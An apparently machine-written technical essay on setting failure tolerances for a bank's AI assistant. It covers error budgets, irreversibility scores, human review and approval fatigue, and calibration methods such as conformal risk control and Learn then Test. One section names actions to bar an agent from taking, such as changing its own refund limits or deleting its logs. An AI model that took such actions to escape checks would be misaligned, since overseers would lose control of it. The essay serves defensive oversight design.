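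*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) assigns actions default irreversibility scores, from 0 for reading data to 1 for permanent deletion. A database entry that can still be rolled back scores 0.20, a sent email 0.80 and a completed payment 0.90. In *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), two uses of the same tool, such as reading a few records and exporting them in bulk, can fall in different tiers, so the tool's name isn't enough to classify an action.

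Better recovery can justify a looser tolerance. Suppose the bank paid refunds only into accounts it holds itself, and could then recover 80% of the money it lost to mistakes. The average harm would fall from $500 to $100, and the $2,000 cap would allow 20 failures, or 0.5%. The staff rate would now be the lowest limit, so the tolerance could rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. The bank would need evidence for the 80% figure, because people judge reversibility differently. In *Can You Undo It?*, one author reviewed 148 tools with AI help, and only 75 of the ratings matched the project's draft, while 67 were stricter.

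Failures that nobody notices belong in a stricter tier, because they continue to do harm and are never counted against the error budget. *Evaluation Blindness* classed 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning that no alert went off and people found the problem through an audit, a review or a complaint. Public incidents are an unrepresentative sample, but the paper's account of Air Canada's chatbot shows how easily a customer can rely on a seemingly general answer before discovering that it is wrong. The chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a tribunal held the airline liable. The bank should therefore put answers about fees, deadlines and eligibility in the 2% tier, even when they involve no account data.

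A model can be allowed to fail more often if a person reviews its actions before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. Suppose 1% of the bank's 4,000 proposed refunds are wrong and an employee catches 90% of those. Four of the 40 bad refunds go through, which just meets the budget. The employee's review reduces the risk tenfold, which is roughly the minimum reduction required for SIL 1.

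That calculation assumes that the employee keeps paying attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many requests start approving them by reflex. If the bank's reviewer caught only half of the bad refunds, 20 would go through, five times the budget. For medium-risk actions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends instead notifying the user and leaving a short window, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. It keeps mandatory approval for irreversible or costly actions. To set its tolerance, the bank should plant errors among the requests and measure the share that reviewers catch, because having a review step is little evidence that errors get caught.

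### Actions to forbid by rule

Some actions shouldn't be assigned a tolerable failure rate at all. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that a harm needs a preventive barrier if it is both irreversible and large enough to exceed the organisation's risk appetite, because detecting it afterwards is too late. The organisation can withhold the relevant permission from the agent, or require approval through a separate process that involves no AI agent.

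For the bank, this would bar the assistant from showing one customer's data to another, sending a refund to an account it hasn't matched to the customer, changing its own refund limits, or deleting its logs. The assistant would also have to pass requests for refunds above a fixed amount to staff. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce these rules. For example, the assistant should have access only to the records of the customer who has logged in, so that it can't reveal anyone else's data even if it makes a mistake or someone manipulates it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends applying such prohibitions first, then approving low-risk actions automatically and sending everything else to a person.

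Setting the tolerance to zero wouldn't achieve the same thing, because no finite set of test cases can show that a model's failure rate is zero. Engineers can, however, inspect a permission and test whether it holds. The software that enforces a rule may still have bugs. If a forbidden action happens, the bank should suspend the feature until it finds the cause, as Google would if contacts were exposed.

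### Published tolerances for AI systems

Few organisations have published numerical tolerances for AI deployments, and the clearest table is in *Evaluation Blindness*, which comes from an independent researcher, not from a company that runs such systems. It allows 1 failure per 1,000 requests for decisions such as credit and medical triage, 5 for customer-facing uses, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. Critical failures count as three, high-severity ones as two and low-severity ones as half.

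The table's format is workable, but it gives weak support for any particular rate. The paper says its strictest limit is consistent with banking and consumer-protection rules, but doesn't derive the number from them. In its worked example, a credit assistant has used 50% of its budget, although the paper's formula gives 5%. The invented bank would also fail this standard, because its 5% tolerance for general answers is five times the customer-facing limit even if every failure counts as low severity.

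More industry-focused frameworks grade agents but don't attach failure rates to the grades. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five autonomy tiers for agents at financial firms, which describe how much an agent does alone and who takes over when it can't continue. The paper reports that finance has no shared framework for describing or testing an agent's reliability, even though one bank, BNY, says that 20,000 of its employees are building agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores agents on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act and reversibility.

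AI developers offer little guidance on what rate to choose. According to Nobl9, no AI lab publishes a numerical reliability target for its agents. Nobl9 has an interest in saying this because it sells software for managing such targets, but reviews of developers' safety frameworks found a similar lack of numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers usually define acceptable risk by capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards, instead of by the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 0% on both criteria for a quantitative risk tolerance. These frameworks concern severe risks to public safety, so they would be of little help to a bank even if they contained numbers.

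### Whether a budget licenses harm

A 2% tolerance on 20,000 account answers a month allows 400 wrong ones, which can look like permission to mislead 400 customers. The 19,600 good answers that other customers received do not compensate the people who were misled. A manager who would never agree to give one named customer a wrong balance may approve this tolerance without much thought.

Levy and Perl's comparison with speed limits suggests a reply. Accidents still happen when drivers obey the speed limit, and society implicitly accepts them in exchange for mobility. Levy and Perl consider an explicit rate for an AI system more honest than an implicit one. A bank that states no tolerance still gives wrong answers, but nobody has to justify how many, and customers have no number to challenge.

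This is a good argument for stating the rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is acceptable. Drivers benefit from faster roads and can vote for the people who set speed limits, whereas the bank's customers have no vote on α and much of the saving may go to the bank. The reply also leaves out what the bank owes people after a failure. Nobody knows at the start of the month who will receive the four mistaken refunds, but once the bank finds one, it knows whom it has harmed and should put things right, however much of the budget remains.

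Stating a rate can even increase the harm. Google treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, because a team whose service greatly exceeds its target is missing chances to add features or cut costs. By that logic, a bank that has made only one mistaken refund by late in the month should loosen its checks, an incentive it wouldn't have if it had never set a budget. To avoid this, the bank has to treat the tolerance only as an upper limit on failures, and keep preventing failures below that limit whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

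## Calibrating a threshold with conformal risk control

The bank tolerates failures in up to 2% of cases in its account tier. If its assistant fails more often than that when it answers every question, the bank can use conformal risk control to set a threshold (λ) on the risk score and send staff the questions that score above it.

### The procedure

1. Fix the risk score and the loss. For account answers, the loss is 1 if the assistant releases an answer with an unsupported claim. It is 0 if the answer is sound or goes to staff.
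2. List the candidate thresholds, such as every hundredth from 0 to 1.
3. Draw n cases at random from the kind of traffic the threshold will apply to, and have reviewers label them. Include answers that an earlier threshold held back, since the bank needs to know which of those would have failed.
4. Add up the losses at each candidate threshold.
5. Choose the largest λ for which

(sum of losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

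With 999 labelled answers and a tolerance of 2%, the number of failures that pass plus one can be at most 20 (2% of 1,000), so at most 19 failures may pass.

| Threshold λ (invented example) | Answers released, of 999 | Failures released | (Failures + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 610 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.30 | 760 | 12 | 1.3% |
| 0.31 | 770 | 13 | 1.4% |
| 0.40 | 850 | 19 | 2.0% |
| 0.41 | 858 | 20 | 2.1% |
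| 1.00 | 999 | 50 | 5.1% |

The bank chooses a threshold of 0.40, which sends about 15% of questions to staff. The 2% is a marginal risk, measured over all questions, including those sent to staff. The selective risk among the 850 released answers is 2.2%.

The guarantee covers failures as the reviewers label them. If the reviewers miss a fifth of all failures, a limit of 2% on labelled failures allows a true failure rate of about 2.5%.

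Papers differ on whether a higher threshold is more or less cautious. In the original paper on conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues make outputs more cautious as λ rises, so losses fall and the rule picks the smallest λ that passes. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) use the opposite order, as the bank does. Their system scores each action that an agent proposes on a phone and executes those at or below the largest threshold that passes. They say that a 1% budget limits the harmful share of executed actions, but their formula divides by all proposed actions. If the system blocked half of the proposals, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful.

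### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has four conditions:

- The calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable.
- The loss is always between 0 and 1.
- Lowering the threshold never increases the loss on any case.
- There is a safe extreme setting at which the loss is certain to be at most α. For the bank, this is sending everything to staff, which has a loss of 0.

If these conditions hold, the expected loss on the next case is at most α. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues add a continuity condition, which is unnecessary when the list of candidate thresholds is finite.

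The first step of the proof is to assume that the bank also knows the label of the next case, and so has 1,000 labelled cases. It could then choose the largest λ at which the losses on all 1,000 add up to at most 20. We call this λ the ideal threshold.

The ideal threshold depends on which cases are in the pile, not on their order. Because the cases are exchangeable, the next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at the ideal threshold is the average loss of the pile, which is at most 2%.

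The bank doesn't know the last label, so the rule adds 1 to the sum, as if the next case were certain to fail. Any threshold that passes under this assumption would also pass with the true label, so the bank's threshold is never higher than the ideal one. Since a lower threshold can't increase the loss, the expected loss at the bank's threshold is also at most 2%. If no candidate passes, the bank uses the safe extreme.

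The rule is only slightly more cautious than it has to be. For independent cases with continuous scores, the original paper proves that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), or 1.8% with 999 cases. This assumes the assistant would exceed the tolerance without a threshold.

The guarantee means that the expected number of failures over a month's 20,000 account questions is at most 400, which is the whole error budget. The actual number varies, mostly because of which answers were in the calibration set. The failure rate's spread of 0.44 percentage points across calibration sets amounts to about 88 failures a month, while random variation within the month adds a spread of only about 20.

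### Asking for 95% confidence

Under the average guarantee, the true failure rate can still exceed 2% for a little under half of calibration sets. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) develops the stricter guarantee, which limits that share to a chosen error level δ, such as 5%. The paper is about models that return a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses, but the same calculation works for a release threshold.

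The method calculates an upper confidence bound on the true failure rate for each candidate threshold, then chooses the largest λ for which the bound is below α at λ and every lower threshold. With yes-or-no losses, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. If the true failure rate were 2%, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer failures in 999 independent cases would be 3.8%, and the chance of 13 or fewer would be 6.5%. At 95% confidence, the bank can therefore let at most 12 failures pass, compared with 19 under the average guarantee.

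The number of candidate thresholds doesn't matter here, because the failure rate can only rise with λ. The method can choose a threshold above the value of λ where the true rate reaches 2% only if the bound at that value was wrong, and the bound at any one value is wrong at most 5% of the time.

The choice of bound makes a large difference at low tolerances. The simplest one in the paper, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds a fixed margin to the observed failure rate:

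margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 999 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The bank could not support a tolerance of 2% even if it saw no failures. It would need about 3,750 cases without a failure to support that tolerance. Bates and colleagues include this bound only as an illustration. For losses that can take values between 0 and 1, they recommend a bound that adapts to how much the losses vary.

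In the invented table, requiring 95% confidence lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises the share of questions sent to staff from 15% to 24%. If scores don't tie, the true failure rate when 12 failures are allowed to pass averages 1.3%, or about 260 failures a month. The bank would normally leave a third of its error budget unused to be confident that it isn't over the limit. With more labelled answers, less of the budget goes unused. With 9,999, the average guarantee allows 199 failures among them and the 95% guarantee allows about 176.

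Neither kind of guarantee is new for yes-or-no losses. Hulsman (2022) showed in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that conformal risk control gives the same result as ordinary conformal prediction for these losses. The method of Bates and colleagues gives the same result as conformal prediction set up to produce a tolerance region, a kind of guarantee that statisticians have studied since the 1940s. Hulsman also shows how to convert a high-confidence guarantee into an average one, though the general conversion is loose. For example, a limit of 2% with 95% confidence guarantees only an average of at most 6.9%, because every case could fail in the 5% of calibrations where the limit may not hold.

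### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extended the high-confidence guarantee to losses that can go up or down as a setting changes, and to systems with several settings. For each candidate setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds α. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few failures if the risk were exactly α. For 12 failures in 999 cases and a tolerance of 2%, the p-value is 3.8%. A small enough p-value rejects the hypothesis and certifies the setting.

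The more settings a team tests, the more likely it is to certify a bad one by luck. Learn then Test limits the chance of even one such mistake. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of settings. With 100 settings, each needs a p-value of 0.05% or less, so the bank could let only six failures pass.

Fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative. The team orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, starting with those it expects to be safest. It then tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. For the bank's simple threshold, this again allows 12 failures. The guarantee holds even if the order is poor, though the search may then end early.

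The team can then choose any certified setting, including the one that released the most answers on the same data. *Learn then Test* can also require several risks to stay within their limits at once. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses ordinary conformal risk control for hallucinations, which depend on one threshold, and fixed-sequence testing for omissions, which depend on two settings.

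Sometimes a team wants to see the trade-off before it decides what failure rate to accept. The bank might see that tolerating 2.5% would send far fewer questions to staff. But changing α after seeing the results breaks the ordinary guarantee. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) instead calculates upper bounds on the risk that hold at all thresholds at once, so the bound is still valid at whichever threshold the user picks. In the experiments in *Learn then Test*, a bound of this kind performed poorly, because it has to hold at every setting when the user needs only one. A bank should therefore settle its tolerance beforehand if it can.

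### How many labelled cases a tolerance needs

With n calibration cases, the lowest tolerance α that the average guarantee can support is 1/(n + 1), which is the bound when no calibration failures pass. A tolerance of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 cases. With 998, the bound is at least 1/999, just over 0.1%, so the bank would have to send every refund to staff.

A 95% guarantee needs about three times as many cases. If the true failure rate is α, the chance that n independent cases contain no failures is (1 − α)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/α, known as the rule of three. It takes 299 failure-free cases to support a tolerance of 1%, and 2,995 to support 0.1%.

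| Tier (invented example) | Tolerance (α) | Fewest cases, average guarantee | Fewest cases, 95% confidence | Failures allowed in 999, average guarantee | Failures allowed in 999, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General answers | 5% | 19 | 59 | 49 | 38 |
| Account answers | 2% | 49 | 149 | 19 | 12 |
| Refunds | 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 0 | Too few cases |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. In its example, with a tolerance of 10% and 1,000 cases, the true error rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. For refunds, 1,000 cases are barely enough to use the method.

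Suppose 1% of the refunds the assistant proposes are wrong. A calibration set of 999 proposals would contain about ten bad ones, and the threshold would have to be below the lowest risk score among them. If the score did not distinguish bad refunds from good ones, only about 9% of refunds would go through. A score that did so well would release many more, but one bad refund with a low risk score is enough to send most of the good ones to staff.

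The average guarantee is also weak protection for refunds. The failure rate would average about 0.1% across calibration sets, but in about one set in seven it would be above 0.2%. The bank would then expect more than eight bad refunds a month against a budget of four, and it could not detect the problem from its calibration data, which would show no released failures.

For 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label 2,995 proposals, about three weeks' worth, and the threshold would have to exclude every bad one. If they labelled a whole month's 4,000 proposals, the threshold could let three bad ones through under the average guarantee but still none at 95% confidence, which requires about 4,740 cases to allow one. The bank could do this work, but it would have to repeat much of it whenever the assistant changed. For refunds, calibration is therefore better as an addition to fixed rules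 and human review than as a replacement.

### When a lower threshold can increase the loss

The bank's loss meets the theorem's conditions because sending an answer to staff can only remove a failure. If the bank also counted a delay to a valid refund as a loss of 0.1, lowering the threshold would stop some bad refunds but delay many good ones, so the average loss could rise or fall. Sending everything to staff would also no longer be a safe extreme, because the average loss would be close to 0.1.

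The error rate among released answers can also rise when the threshold falls, if lowering it removes good answers faster than bad ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a related difficulty with actions. A model that lists possible answers can lengthen the list until it includes the right one, but no setting makes a given action more or less acceptable. If a setting changes which action the agent takes, a stricter setting may lead to a worse action.

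Without the condition on the loss, the ordinary rule can pick a bad threshold by chance. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse an artificial example from the original paper. In a version with the bank's numbers, the true failure rate is 3% at each of 100 thresholds, and failures at one threshold are independent of failures at the others. The only safe option is to send every case to staff. With 999 cases, each threshold has about a 2% chance of showing 19 or fewer failures. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is almost 90%, and the rule then uses such a threshold. The expected failure rate is therefore about 2.6%, although the rule was supposed to keep it at or below 2%.

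In the original paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggested restoring the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss meets the theorem's conditions, but the chosen setting can be very cautious if the loss rises a lot at any cautious setting.

Two papers from 2026 instead measure how much the expected loss can exceed α. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves that the excess depends on the stability of the rule that picks the threshold. If leaving a case out when picking the threshold raises the loss on that case by at most β on average, the team can aim for α − β and still keep the expected loss within α. For losses that satisfy the conditions of the original theorem, β is 0.

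Angelopoulos derives β for the error rate among released answers. With 999 cases and a tolerance of 2%, β is about 0.2 percentage points for each place that the threshold can move in the ranking of scores when one case is left out. Moving ten places would use up almost the whole tolerance. The threshold should move little if the score ranks answers well, but the team has to estimate the movement by resampling its data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

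Aldirawi and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require such an estimate. For independent cases and m candidate thresholds, the expected loss exceeds α by at most an amount proportional to √(ln m / n). The bound requires the rule's last fallback setting to have an average loss of at most α. They also prove that no analysis of the ordinary rule could improve on this rate in general.

With 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, the possible excess is 5.6 percentage points. A team can restore the guarantee by subtracting the excess from its target, but the adjusted target would be above zero only with about 7,900 cases at a tolerance of 2%, or more than three million at 0.1%. For low tolerances and yes-or-no losses, Learn then Test is much more practical, since it can support a 2% tolerance with 999 cases even with the Bonferroni correction.

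It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. Aldirawi and colleagues tested an object detector with a target loss of 0.33. The loss exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits with the ordinary rule and about 1% with their adjusted rule. But the ordinary guarantee covers only the average loss, which was close to the target under the ordinary rule. The experiment therefore supports leaving a margin more than it shows that the ordinary rule fails.

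### Common mistakes

The bank should tune its checker on cases outside the calibration set and freeze it before calibration. If it instead adjusts the checker's instructions until the known failures in the calibration set all get high scores, very few of those failures will pass at a high threshold, so the rule will choose a high threshold. New failures won't score as high, so more of them will pass. If the bank also wants to test the result, it should label a third set.

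The ordinary rule needs no correction for searching along a single threshold. But its guarantee doesn't cover calibrating 20 versions of the checker on the same cases and keeping the one that releases the most answers, because that version may have done well by luck. If each of 20 unsafe versions independently had a 5% chance of passing a test, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The team can choose a version on its tuning data and calibrate only that one, or it can include all the versions in Learn then Test and accept the stricter tests its correction requires.

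Answers from one conversation often fail together, for instance because the assistant misunderstood the customer at the start, so counting them as independent overstates the evidence. Suppose the bank's 999 answers come from 333 conversations with three answers each, and failures within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual approximation for clustered samples, they carry about as much information as 500 independent answers. With 500 answers, a 2% tolerance at 95% confidence allows at most four failures. This is equivalent to about eight in 999, compared with the 12 allowed if all 999 answers were independent.

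The same problem affects agents, whose tasks contain many steps. Feng and colleagues split their data by trajectory, the full sequence of steps in a task, where they can. This helps prevent steps from the same task from appearing in both the calibration and test data, but the steps within the calibration set remain related. It would be safer for the bank to treat each conversation as one case and use the share of its answers that fail as the loss. This loss still satisfies the theorem, and n becomes 333. The limit then applies to the average across conversations, so a long conversation counts no more than a short one. If answers in long conversations fail more often, the failure rate across all answers could be above 2% even though the guarantee holds.

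## Letting the model decline to answer

At a threshold of 0.40, the assistant passes 15% of account questions to staff. Its failures therefore stay within 2% of all questions but make up 2.2% of the answers customers receive.

### Marginal risk and selective risk

Selective risk leaves declined questions out of the denominator, so it depends on coverage, the share of questions that a model answers:

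selective risk = marginal risk / coverage

A model that answers half its questions and fails on 3% of those has a marginal risk of 1.5%. Its operator could truthfully claim to meet a 2% limit, even though 3% of the answers its users receive are failures. A model that answered only a tenth of its questions could get a fifth of those wrong and still have a marginal risk of 2%.

| Threshold λ (invented example) | Coverage | Failures released, of 999 cases | Marginal risk | Selective risk |
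|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 61% | 5 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 76% | 12 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.40 | 85% | 19 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 50 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend marginal risk when there is a fixed risk budget, because limiting it also limits the expected total harm, and selective risk when only low-risk cases should be released. The bank's cap on refund losses is a monthly total, so marginal risk suits it. The bank's 2% tolerance for account answers came from the failure rate of staff, who answer every question they get, so selective risk is the fair comparison. By that measure, a threshold of 0.40 is slightly too high.

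### Chow's rule

The oldest rule for declining, which Chow developed in papers of 1957 and 1970, treats each case separately. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, giving it costs p times the cost of an error on average, while declining has a fixed cost. The model should therefore answer when

p < cost of declining / cost of an error

When the assistant sends an account question to staff, the bank loses the $4 it would have saved had the assistant answered. A wrong answer does $80 of harm. Under Chow's rule, the assistant should answer when the chance of failure is below 5%.

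*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the scoring of AI tests. It proposes stating in the instructions how confident a model must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the required confidence is 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

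A cut-off for each case is different from a tolerance for the average. Suppose 80% of account questions have a 1% chance of failure and the other 20% have a 6% chance. If the assistant answers everything, its average failure rate is 2%, which meets the tolerance. But answering one of the harder questions saves $4 and does $4.80 of expected harm, so Chow's rule would send those questions to staff. The failure rate among the remaining answers would then be 1%.

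Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that a model can answer the most cases within an average error tolerance by declining those whose chance of error is above a cut-off. This cut-off is at or above the tolerance, because easy cases lower the average and so allow the model to answer some harder ones.

It is therefore a mistake to use the cost ratio as the average tolerance, as an appendix to Kotte's *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) does. The bank would then accept an average rate of 5%, at which harm cancels the assistant's whole benefit.

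Chow's rule also requires the true chance of error for each case, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has this in practice. A language model's own confidence can be a poor substitute. On one set of questions people typed into Google, the models Kotte tested were 81% confident on average and wrong 80% of the time.

### Guaranteeing the error rate among answers

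Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the unknown probabilities with a ranking and a set of labelled cases. Their procedure takes a trained model, a target for selective risk and a confidence level, and searches for a cut-off:

1. Sort the labelled cases by the model's confidence and try the middle case as the cut-off.
2. Count the failures among the cases at or above the cut-off, and calculate an upper bound on the selective risk.
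3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower cut-off, which accepts more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. Keep halving the range, which takes ten steps with 1,000 cases, then report the last cut-off and its bound.

The procedure divides the permitted chance of error among the steps, as the Bonferroni correction does. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it answered every time. With a 2% target and 99.9% confidence, it answered for 85% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a harder collection, the procedure guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% while answering for almost 60% of images, counting an answer as right if any of the network's five best guesses was correct.

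Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object that this search may not find a cut-off that meets the target. Selective risk can both rise and fall as the cut-off increases, so the search can discard the half of the range that contains a suitable cut-off. Users therefore have to check that the reported bound is below the target.

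Their own method applied conformal risk control to abstention by language models. Gemini Pro wrote one answer to each question and then ten more with some randomness. The researchers asked the model how many of the ten agreed with the first answer, and had it abstain if too few did. On a dataset with long answers, the model abstained less often with this method than with one based on the probability it gave its own text. However, checking for agreement can't catch an error that the model makes every time. The method also counts an abstention as zero loss, so it limits marginal risk, which is averaged over all questions rather than only those the model answers.

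Ordinary conformal risk control can't be applied directly to selective risk, because the running total can move both up and down as the threshold rises, since one bad answer offsets 49 good ones at a 2% tolerance. Wang and colleagues construct an example with independent cases in which the largest threshold that passes on the calibration data misses the selective target on average. They also show that if the expected loss exceeds its limit by β, selective risk can exceed the tolerance by β divided by coverage. At 20% coverage, an excess of 0.2 percentage points can therefore become a full point. Angelopoulos's bound for selective classification adds only β, which is too optimistic.

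Wang and colleagues' fix starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, then allows a small move beyond it. How far the threshold can move depends on the gap between the tolerance and the error rate, multiplied by coverage. If the bank started at 0.20 and the rates in its table were the true ones, I calculate from their less conservative formula that the threshold could move past at most six of the 389 cases above it.

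Bai and Jin's guarantee assumes only exchangeability. It limits the expected share of failures among the cases a model answers in a batch, counting the share as zero if the model answers none. For a batch of one question, this is the same as limiting marginal risk, so the guarantee adds little for an assistant that answers questions one at a time.

The bank can instead apply Learn then Test to only the answered cases. If the true selective risk at a threshold of 0.20 were 2%, the chance of seeing five or fewer failures in 610 answers would be 1.7%, so that threshold passes at 95% confidence. At 0.30, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer failures in 760 answers would be 25%, so that threshold fails. Of the thresholds in the table, only 0.20 has a 95% guarantee on selective risk, and it sends 39% of questions to staff.

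### The minimum share a model must decline

Some declining is unavoidable when a model's failure rate without declining, μ, is above the tolerance α. Let d be the share of cases it declines. At most α(1 − d) of all cases can be failures that it releases. The declined cases can contain at most d failures, which happens if every one of them would have failed. Together these have to account for all the failures:

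μ ≤ α(1 − d) + d

Rearranging gives the minimum:

d ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Suppose the bank's assistant would fail on 6% of account questions if it answered them all. To keep failures to 2% of the questions it answers, it has to decline at least 0.04/0.98, or about 4.1%, of all questions. Out of 20,000 questions, it would decline 817 and fail on 383 of the 19,183 it answers. This works only if all 817 declined questions would have failed, so the risk score has to rank failures perfectly.

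Real scores fall well short of that. Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network had nearly the same failure rate and target as the bank, so it had to decline at least 4.6% of images, but it declined 15%. Part of the difference comes from requiring 99.9% confidence. In the bank's calibration sample, where the failure rate was 5%, the minimum is 3.1%. Using the bank's score, the model has to decline somewhere between 15% and 24% of the sample to bring the selective risk down to 2%, even without a margin for confidence.

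A confidence score that doesn't distinguish valid outputs from invalid ones can't lower the error rate to the target unless the model declines every question. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that hallucinates 10% of the time and reports the same confidence for valid and invalid outputs. A cut-off then accepts either all outputs, 10% of which are wrong, or none. The confidence can still be perfectly calibrated, as it is when the model always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time.

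Mohandas concludes that confidence cut-offs alone guarantee nothing. The argument holds for a cut-off chosen without testing it on labelled cases, but not for one set by conformal risk control or Learn then Test. If the confidence score were useless, these methods would set the cut-off so that the model declined nearly every case.

Mohandas's alternative is to generate many answers to the same question and have an automatic verifier check each one. The system answers only when the results give statistical confidence that the failure rate for that question is within the limit. The experiments used a tolerance of 40% and at most 40 generations per question. At a tolerance of 2%, the paper's formula would require about 7,900 generations per question with no failures. The reported results also don't match the formula. At 40%, the formula requires at least 17 generations to approve a question,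 but the paper reports an average of 9.3 for easy questions, all of which the system approved.

### How often a guarantee is possible

Kotte, an independent researcher, tested how often language models can meet a selective target. The study used eight datasets and six open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were finding names in text, extracting data into a fixed format, answering factual questions and answering multiple-choice questions. Kotte combined the models and datasets with six confidence scores and targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, giving 716 configurations.

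Kotte's procedure tests the error rate among released outputs, called the selective risk, starting at the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure, as in Learn then Test. A threshold that passes has a selective risk within the target with 90% confidence. Kotte calls the procedure conformal risk control, but the basic version of that method limits only marginal risk, and only on average.

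Few configurations passed, and how many did depended on the statistical bound used. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin based only on the number of outputs. Bernstein's adds a smaller margin when losses vary little. A third method simulates bets that each loss will be below the target, and approves a threshold if the stake grows tenfold. If the true risk were above the target, the stake would grow that much at most 10% of the time.

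| Configurations (Kotte) | Total | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| Losses vary little | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Losses vary more | 628 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The betting method certified 57% more configurations than Hoeffding's bound without any change to the models. But the choice of bound mattered mainly where failures were already rare. When losses varied more, even the best method certified only 1.3% of configurations. At a target of 10%, data extraction was the only task that passed at every model size. Its average failure rate was 3.3%, and its documents followed templates, which may have made it unusually easy. For factual questions, the average failure rate was 62%, so any valid method would have to decline at least 58% of them to meet that target.

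No bound was best in every case. At a target of 40%, Hoeffding's bound certified 57 of 179 configurations, the betting method 55 and Bernstein's bound 48. Bernstein's bound includes a fixed penalty that can outweigh its advantage when losses vary a lot.

The guarantees held on test data from the same datasets. Over five random splits, only one of the betting method's 409 certified results exceeded its target, but 14 of 16 runs exceeded theirs when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. The low pass rate is weaker evidence about current models, because the models tested were small or older and had high failure rates. It also provides little evidence about the share of tasks that can pass, because each dataset appears many times. A team can still start as Kotte did, by measuring μ before calibrating. If μ is far above the tolerance, improving the model will help more than improving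 the bound.

### What declining costs

A threshold is useful only if staff can handle the cases above it. With 20,000 account questions a month, the bank's staff would receive about 3,000 at a threshold of 0.40, 4,800 at 0.30 and 7,800 at 0.20. If they can handle 4,000 a month, a threshold of 0.30 would add 800 questions to the backlog every month. The bank could send fewer questions to staff by removing doubtful claims from an answer instead of withholding all of it, but some questions would still need a person.

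*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes capping the share of declined cases when the limit is how fast they can be handled. Franc and colleagues express the same limit as a minimum coverage, and show that the best rule again applies a cut-off to each case's chance of error. For the bank, a minimum coverage of 80% would give a selective risk between 1.5% and 2.4% in the calibration sample. The bank might meet its tolerance, but it couldn't show this with 95% confidence from 999 cases.

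Most methods don't guarantee coverage. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) says that the work it reviewed maximises coverage or reports it afterwards, and proposes requiring both a minimum coverage and a maximum selective risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds a guarantee on usefulness. A joint requirement may be impossible to meet, but the bank would learn this before launch rather than from a growing queue.

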